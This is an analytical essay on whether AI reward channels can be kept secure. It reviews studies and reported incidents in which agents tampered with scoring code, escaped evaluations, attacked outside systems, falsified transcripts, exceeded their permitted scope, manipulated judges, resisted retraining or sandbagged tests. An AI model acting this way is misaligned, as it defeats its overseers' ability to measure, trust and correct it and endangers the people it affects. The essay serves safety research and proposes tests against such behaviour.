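Some agents can change far more than a simulated bucket. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its own harness, the software that runs a language model, gives it tools and often records its scores. It tests each new version on a set of tasks and keeps the versions that seem to do best.

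Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, looked for edits that broke the integrity of this process. In one, two lines in a much larger change replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving the result.

To find an auditor, the researchers first had a language model insert pairs of edits into real code changes. One edit in each pair tampered, and the other served a similar purpose harmlessly. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, found 74.9% of the tampering edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. They then used it to audit published records from five systems. ScientistOne, an automated research system, edits its workspace rather than evolving its own harness.

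| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings still present in the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |

In DGM and HyperAgents, some problems that appeared in the first ten iterations were still there after 80 to 100. Choosing the best-scoring version did not remove them and could favour an edit that inflated the score. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned the code that evaluates results, the part most like a reward function.

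The percentages are only rough. The definition of tampering ignores intent, so an honest programming error can count as tampering. If a change contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of being flagged, the auditor would wrongly flag about 48% of such changes. That figure probably overstates the problem, because the researchers had designed the harmless edits to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed about a quarter of the planted cases.

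The audit doesn't show that these agents wanted to cheat, but a careless edit can separate the reward from human judgement as thoroughly as a deliberate one, so a reward button needs protection from accidents too. The claim that an agent can't alter the code behind the button is false if the agent is allowed to edit its own scoring code.

Removing that permission can help a lot. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied agents that build machine learning systems. The agents often tried, without instruction, to tamper with the program that evaluated them, and locking that program eliminated the attempts. This is encouraging evidence for security against those agents, but the lock worked by removing the opportunity, so we learn little about what they would do if they found a way around it.

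A more persistent model may find a weakness that earlier models did not. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in ways its pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. In one case, OpenAI reports, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. A test that stopped after half an hour would not have revealed this difference.

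### Grading the evidence

Uuk and colleagues' review, published in October 2026, assesses 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to humans losing control of an AI. Three of its authors rated whether each study measured the right property, covered enough of it, and would apply outside the experiment. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

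Several of the properties are directly relevant to the reward channel. The evidence for reward hacking, persuasion and strategic deception was weakly plausible. Two studies gave conflicting evidence on autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep the copies running. The evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, which includes recognising a test.

The verdict provides only weak support for both the security assumption and its denial. Five of the eight judgements rest on one or two studies, and none of the studies received the top rating for how well its results would apply in the real world. The reviewers also favoured influential studies, which probably gave striking examples of bad behaviour more weight than tests that found none.

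The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so its judgement on situational awareness is a poor guide to 2026 models, some of which reason at length about how an evaluation will grade them.

Better experiments will not fill every gap in the evidence. Uuk and colleagues point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. For example, researchers cannot ethically let an AI threaten a judge's real family to see whether the judge gives in. Developers will have to decide when to stop relying on some parts of the assumption without ever having strong evidence that those parts are false.

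METR's *June 2026 progress report* gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. This is more reassuring about escaped copies than about a reward button, because an AI can cheat for its next reward without seeking long-term power.

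### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked outside systems, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents later changed evaluation settings and obtained private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026).

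After this, any reasonable claim that out-of-the-box strategies are infeasible for present systems has to name a particular model and channel. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in another cybersecurity evaluation in which models exceeded the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

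The July attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. An AI's decision to attack depends on what it believes about the reward channel, so developers can't rely on it to leave the channel alone just because an attack would gain it nothing.

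Impossible tasks made matters worse. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these. If an AI thinks it cannot earn a reward honestly, it gains nothing by cooperating, so even a small chance of stealing the reward looks attractive. Byrnes's AI could reach that point if its business failed and the $1 billion became unattainable. Security tests should therefore include tasks with no honest solution and give the AI a way to report this and still be rewarded.

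The incident does not show whether a channel built to resist such agents would have withstood them. OpenAI was running the agents with fewer safeguards than it uses for released models, and it has since tightened its containment. The agents were also attacking an evaluation, which is similar to a reward channel but does not necessarily have the same defences. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary of METR's report that the investigation did not cover how effective the safeguards were.

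The Hugging Face incident is a clearer warning about detection. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The security alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. A plan that depends on noticing an attack quickly therefore needs records that the AI cannot alter.

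### Giving the assumption an expiry date

If developers can rely on the security assumption only for a while, they should decide beforehand what will make them stop. A reasonable procedure starts with the five things the AI can't do if the assumption holds. The tests below are a possible minimum, and in each one the testers instruct the AI to succeed.

| What the AI supposedly cannot do | Test | Result that ends reliance |
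|---|---|---|
| Press or steal the button | The AI tries to get a press through testers who play staff and contractors | One unauthorised person reaches a replica of the button |
| Alter the code or memory | The AI attacks an isolated copy of the whole channel | One altered reward, or permission to alter one |
| Build a substitute | The AI tries to deliver a reward without the real button | The channel accepts one false signal |
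| Manipulate or coerce the judges | Trained judges assess work with known flaws, with and without contact with the AI | Contact raises approval of flawed work by more than an agreed margin |
| Send out copies | The AI attempts each stage of escape separately on isolated machines | It completes any agreed stage without help |

Testing each stage of an escape separately gives earlier warning than waiting for a complete escape. If an escape has four independent stages and the AI succeeds at each half the time, it completes all four about 6% of the time. At an 80% success rate per stage, this rises to about 41%. A developer who measured only complete escapes could see a rare failure become common from one model to the next.

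The judges' resistance to manipulation is harder to test. The persuasion experiments suggest how to measure the effect of conversation, but no acceptable experiment can use real threats. Developers could instead stop relying on the judges once the AI can identify them and hire people without supervision, since it would then have the means to threaten them.

Developers should repeat the tests before every increase in the AI's capability or access. Access includes money, tools, internet connections, time to think and contact with other copies of the AI. The July incident mostly involved agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, so a model that is safe to rely on when it uses little reasoning can be unsafe when it uses much more. Testing only finished models would also be too late. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code increased during one training run,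 which reinforced them. Testing versions saved at different points in a run would reveal such a trend.

Before testing begins, developers should write down which results would end their reliance on the assumption, because with a product to launch they will be tempted to explain away a bad result. An unclear result should count as a failure. In August 2026, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it had only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Tampering during ordinary work should also end reliance immediately, however well the model did in its tests.

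Passing test results should apply only to the named model, tools and budgets, and should expire on a fixed date unless someone repeats the tests. Once the developers stop relying on the reward channel, they should withdraw the AI's access to money and the internet and give it no new tasks until a stronger channel passes.

An AI that expects to lose its rewards if it reveals a dangerous ability has a reason to fail the tests on purpose. Offering it one press of the reward button for each weakness it finds would not help much if it expected 100 more presses by staying in service. The developers would have to promise that passing a test would not reduce the AI's future rewards, and keep giving it those rewards after taking away its access. Even then, an AI that hoped to seize far more reward later might hide its best attack.

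## Removing the assumption to see how much it carries

When a reward channel fails its tests, the developers need to know how much of their plan they can still rely on. They can find out by listing the plan's conclusions and checking which ones still follow without the assumption that the channel is secure.

Without the assumption, we don't know whether the AI could steal its reward. A conclusion that depended on the assumption loses its support but may still be true. The AI might do honest work because it likes the task or because theft looks too risky. But the proposal would then need a new premise, supported by argument, about the AI's values or its chances of successful theft.

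### What is left of the reward button

Byrnes's plan is meant to produce an AI that wants a human to press the button, does useful work in exchange for presses, and can safely be asked for that work for a time.

*Reward button alignment* calls getting the AI to want the button pressed alignment on "easy mode" because the press is conspicuous and the reward channel is secure. Without the assumption that the channel is secure, only the first reason remains. A few presses on camera would still teach the AI to value the sight of a hand on the button, even if the channel were poorly secured, so the AI would at least start out wanting the press.

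An AI that can write to its own reward memory might not keep the values that human-given rewards taught it. Each time it rewards itself this way, it learns to value doing so, and the rewards humans give may come to matter very little. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to prefer keeping its current values, even when changing them would bring more reward, so such an AI might leave its memory alone. But it would have the same reason to stop the developers from retraining it.

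The AI's useful work depends much more heavily on the security assumption. One reader of Byrnes's post compares the AI to someone who writes a book only for the money and would rather have the money without writing the book. Without the security assumption, the AI works only if working earns it more reward than seizing the reward channel would, which is the extra premise Bostrom's token scheme tries to supply. Some work might continue anyway, because an AI that planned to seize the button in six months would have reason to earn trust and money until then. Developers could therefore get excellent results for months from an AI for which the security assumption was false.

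Without the assumption, the claim that the work is safe fails completely. Byrnes expects that an AI with enough power would probably want to wipe out most or all humans, because they could interfere with its button. He also considers that it might instead "domesticate" them into enthusiastic button pressers. Either way, it would see human power as a threat, since people could use that power to destroy reward buttons. A security failure is so dangerous because the AI still wants the button press, which is the conclusion that survives best without the assumption.

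The result depends on which half of the assumption is removed. If the reward channel is secure but people are open to manipulation, the AI still has to get someone to press the button, and it may still do so partly through honest work. If nobody can manipulate the judges but the AI has learned to write its own rewards, it has no reason to work for the judges because it needs nothing from them.

Byrnes also considers whether interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI, could make up for weak security, but he doubts that it would help much. Finding that the AI was trying to escape would only confirm what he already expected. If the developers could use interpretability to change what the AI wanted, they would hardly need the button any more.

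### New options that nobody tested

Security makes Byrnes's problem easier partly because it limits which actions the AI can think of and carry out. He explains why this matters in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), which reviews a dispute about what happens to an AI's good behaviour when its abilities grow. In 2022, the alignment researcher Nate Soares had argued that an AI would at some point become able to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment would fail to keep up. Soares called this the sharp left turn.

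Byrnes attributes such growth to the ability to produce ideas, pick out the good ones, and build on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data. An AI with the same ability could keep finding options that its developers had never considered.

To show what this does to values, he imagines a demigod named Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted them to pass on their genes, so she gave them drives that worked well in Africa at the time, including a liking for sweet food. She then left them alone until 2025. People still have the same drives and roughly the same brains, but they have used them to invent ice cream, video games and birth control pills. Ev tested her design thoroughly, but only against the options that existed 100,000 years ago.

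Experiments correct people's false beliefs about how the world works, which is why human abilities carried over from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons. Nothing similar corrected people's values towards what Ev had intended. A reward button does continually correct an AI, but only towards whatever delivers the reward.

Suppose the AI has seen a human press the button fifty times. Its value function has had no feedback on a drug that makes people eager to press it, or on a device that the AI invents eight months into the job. The security assumption rules out all such options. To make that assumption true, engineers would need defences against attacks that nobody, including the AI, had thought of when they built the channel.

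Testing the AI before use would help, and Byrnes supports it, but he doesn't think it could produce high confidence. He points out that he is still radically uncertain about what humanity will do, although he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine at least his own mind.

### Whether oversight could keep up

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue that alignment should generalise further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarises their view, it is usually easier for people to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for instance, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People could therefore teach an AI their preferences about things nobody can do yet, and the AI could ask when it was unsure.

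This is a good argument about an AI that cares what people want. It gives less support to a reward-button plan, because Byrnes's AI cares about the button being pressed. Such an AI could understand human preferences perfectly and use that knowledge to predict what its judges would approve, overlook or fear.

A reader of Byrnes's review offers a reason for optimism that would apply to either kind of AI. The reader cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much computing (2²⁰). If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can learn from each one and improve the training before they build the next. They could strengthen the reward channel at the same pace. The reader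 accepts that better algorithms would speed up progress, and that AIs improving themselves could defeat the argument.

Byrnes replies that an AI could also become more capable without a larger model or a new training run by its developers, as humans did when they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains. If an AI can learn in this open-ended way, a security test measures only what it knew on the day of the test, and a year of running a business would give it plenty of time to learn more. Byrnes would bet on the change happening more gradually than over a single training run, but he expects people to waste whatever time they get.

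When Byrnes wrote this in early 2025, he thought that public models did not yet have all three abilities to any significant degree, and that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. AI systems have since proved several. But as Byrnes points out, an AI working on mathematics can use proof-checking software to find out with certainty whether a formal proof is correct. Law and running a business have no comparable check, so success in mathematics doesn't show that an AI could teach itself those fields equally well. Attacking a computer is more like mathematics, because the attacker soon finds out whether an attempt has worked. Defences around the machinery may therefore become outdated sooner than progress in other fields would suggest.

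### Paying the AI for a better method

Nobody expects a reward button to stay secure forever, so the more promising version of Byrnes's plan uses it only as a first stage, to get the AI to produce a better alignment method. The button then has to stay secure only until the AI has delivered its method and people have checked it.

The AI could get its press by submitting a correct plan, submitting a wrong plan that convinces people, or subverting the set-up. It prefers whichever is most likely to work. The invented figures below show each route's chance of success if the AI can try only one.

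| Defences in place | Correct plan | Wrong but convincing plan | Subversion | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 40% | Submits a wrong plan |
| Secure reward channel | 20% | 50% | 0% | Submits a wrong plan |
| Excellent checking | 20% | 10% | 40% | Subverts the set-up |
| Both | 20% | 10% | 0% | Looks for a correct plan |

In this example, security makes no difference until the checking is good, and better checking by itself pushes the AI towards subversion. The first-stage plan therefore fails without the security assumption, and even with that assumption, it also needs good checking. Debate between two copies of the AI might improve the checking, but the copies would still share an interest in subversion.

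Byrnes expects subversion to be easier than solving alignment and explaining the solution, since the AI may only have to persuade one person to let it onto the internet. He also thinks AI tools might raise alignment researchers' productivity by about 50% before AIs are capable of open-ended learning, but that tenfold gains, or AIs that replace the researchers, would require that capability. By then the AI could also invent new attacks. If he is right, there may never be a time when an AI is capable enough to solve alignment but still too weak to break out.

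That prediction about the order of events could be wrong. An AI that only reads papers and writes a plan doesn't need the access that the $1 billion job requires, so developers could confine it far more tightly. They could also ask for small pieces of research that people can check one at a time. These measures would make subversion harder without making alignment harder to solve, though they might slow the research.

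A reader of Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* also thinks the order of events matters. This reader expects developers' fixes for reward hacking to work until AIs reach some level of ability. If the fixes last well beyond the point where AIs can do AI research, there is time to automate alignment research too. If they fail before that point, companies will have to invest in alignment to make further progress. The dangerous case is in between, when AIs can automate research into more powerful AI but the fixes fail before AIs can automate alignment research. Another reader objects that this relies on companies learning from their failures, which he thinks they have not done so far.

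### What an uneventful year would prove

In the same discussion, a reader argues that the $1 billion example could end in very good news. If the AI were generally more capable than a human and able to seize the button, but didn't do so for a year, the reader would be far more optimistic about alignment and would expect AIs to be able to automate much of the research. Byrnes agrees that such restraint would obviously be encouraging, but his example is about an AI that can't seize the button, at a time when nobody knows how to stop it from wanting to.

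From outside, these two years could look identical. Suppose that observers begin with 20% confidence that the AI has no wish to seize the button, and that an AI with that wish and a real opportunity would have a 70% chance of trying within the year. After a year without an attempt, their confidence should rise to about 45%:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.45

If security gave the AI no opportunity, their confidence should stay at 20%, because both kinds of AI would have behaved the same way. It should rise very little if the AI was patient enough to wait for a better chance. An uneventful year is therefore good evidence about the AI's motives only if the security assumption was false then, and developers can't responsibly arrange that with a powerful AI. The reader concedes that a security failure could be dangerous, and concludes that people who work on controlling untrustworthy AIs give too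 little attention to protecting the reward button.

A reader of *Reward button alignment* sees a different benefit in training AIs to seek reward. It might, for a time, make them less likely to scheme, which means deceiving people in pursuit of a long-term goal. The reader would also try to make the AI myopic within each episode, so that it had less reason to seize control of the reward process.

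A myopic reward-seeker would keep some of its advantage over a schemer even if the reward channel were imperfectly secure. If it finds a gap in the channel, it will probably use it at once, which does some damage but gives people a chance to notice and repair the gap. A schemer may say nothing about the gap for months. Even a perfectly secure channel would do little to restrain a schemer, since its real goal isn't reward. Developers might reasonably prefer the reward-seeker as long as it really is myopic and its exploits are small and easy to reverse.

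### Experience as the teacher

Removing the assumption also helps test proposals that never state it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their actions instead of from human text. They think human ratings limit an agent because a rater who judges an idea in advance won't reward a good idea they fail to appreciate. They would base the reward on measured results, such as exam marks, profits or carbon dioxide levels. The agent would also keep learning for months or years, without restarting after each short task.

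The user's goal determines how the reward combines these measurements. In a simplified version, the reward is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a measurement and each w is the weight it receives. The agent learns to increase r, while the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the weights. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way.

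Silver and Sutton expect several safety benefits. The agent could notice that it was causing distress and change its behaviour. People could correct a bad reward function step by step, for example by changing the reward of an agent that makes paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. And because real experiments take time, the physical world might slow down the AI's self-improvement. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that the approach needs more safety research.

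The prediction that agents will become very capable mostly holds without the security assumption. However, an agent that can fake its measurements may stop learning the skill they were supposed to measure. A reader of Byrnes's critique points out that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, learned in games where it had practically no way to cheat. The reader suspects that reward hacking might hold back AI abilities as well as alignment. Byrnes thinks developers could avoid this by giving a reward only when they are sure the work is good, or by undoing any reward they regret. Both methods require a reward that the agent can't take for itself.

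Step-by-step correction depends on the security of both the measurements and the user. If the agent inflates the user's step count, the user can complain, and the network can then give steps less weight and heart rate more. This works if the agent can't also fake the heart rate, and if the user knows what is happening and is free to complain. Byrnes describes the choice among combinations of 100 measurements as "a 100-dimensional snake pit". He argues that every available combination would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, so a clever way of choosing among them wouldn't help.

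One of his examples is an agent with five years to help someone learn Spanish. It could send out copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world in case the money proved useful. It could spend some on tutors, or bribe or threaten whoever ran the final exam. An exam is a good measure of how well an ordinary language app teaches, because the app can't bribe or threaten the examiner.

The agent's awareness of distress doesn't protect people either. If the reward depends on signs of distress, the agent gains by making those signs disappear, and it could do that by frightening people or altering them. Physical experiments would still be slow without the assumption, but that mainly delays honest work, such as a drug trial that takes years. The agent could overwrite its reward function in a moment.

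A user could limit the agent's opportunities by giving it short goals, such as improving their fitness over the next hour. Byrnes agrees that this might reduce the danger, but it would remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton consider one of the main attractions. He notes that other Google DeepMind researchers, in their work on MONA, treated long-term strategies that humans don't understand as a danger to avoid.

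The proposal could still be useful for weak agents. Byrnes himself expects this kind of research to produce impressive demonstrations and large profits for quite a while. He also expects developers to train away any early signs of trouble and conclude that they have solved the problem.

Silver and Sutton now both have companies devoted to learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, which Sutton cofounded with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously.

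In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver says that his company will develop its agents in simulations, where people can see how they treat others, including less intelligent agents. This is a sensible precaution because an agent in a simulation has fewer ways to reach real people or the machinery behind its reward, but that also makes its good behaviour there weak evidence of what it would do with more options. Sutton and Javed's own "big world hypothesis", that the world is massively more complex than any simulator, gives further reason for caution, since an agent that leaves the simulation will meet situations that the simulation never contained.

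### The proposals compared

The table applies the deletion test to the main proposals discussed so far. The last column covers the case where the AI gains the abilities ruled out in the second and third columns.

| Proposal | What it assumes about machinery | What it assumes about people | For how long | What remains without this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward button | The AI can't reach the button, code or memory, or send out copies | The AI can't deceive, bribe or threaten them | As long as the AI is in use | An AI that wants the press, at least at first |
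| Reward button as a first stage | The same | The same, and they can recognise a wrong plan | Until people have checked a better method | No reason to expect a correct plan |
| Hidden button | The AI can't reach the scoring software | They catch bad work in ways the AI can't predict | As long as the AI keeps learning | Less desire for the press itself, but a motive to look good |
| Bostrom's reward tokens | Theft always carries a large enough risk of failure | They pay reliably and keep the keys safe | At every moment | An AI that can't forge a key but can steal one |
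| Satisfying cheap desires in advance | A takeover is less likely to succeed than continued payment | The AI trusts them to keep paying | While the AI is too weak to overpower its developers | Less to gain from theft, but a motive to secure future payments by force |
| Risk-averse AI | Theft and rebellion remain risky | The AI trusts their promises | As long as payment looks the safer choice | A dislike of gambles, which does not prevent a nearly certain theft |
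| Boxed Myopic AI | The room is sealed and the reward memory is secure | The operator may be fooled, but others catch serious mistakes in time | Each episode, plus the time needed to check its results | No interest in later episodes, but a motive to get outside help during this one |
| Judging plans by today's reward function | Cameras, sensors and the button report accurately | They press freely and with accurate information | As long as the agent is in use | No direct motive to rewrite the reward function |
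| Decoupled approval | Tampering raises every rating equally | The AI can't persuade them to favour tampering | Throughout training | Little motive for attacks that take several steps |
| MONA | No single step can capture the reward | They judge each step well without seeing its results | Throughout training | No motive from this training for attacks that take several steps |
| Debate for a reward | Neither debater can seize the reward | The judge resists tricks that help both debaters | Until the judge has decided and acted on the result | Two rivals with a shared reason to cooperate in theft |
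| Silver and Sutton's user-guided reward | The agent can't fake the measurements or alter the reward function | Users know what is happening and report it freely | Months or years of continuous learning | A capable agent that users can't reliably steer |
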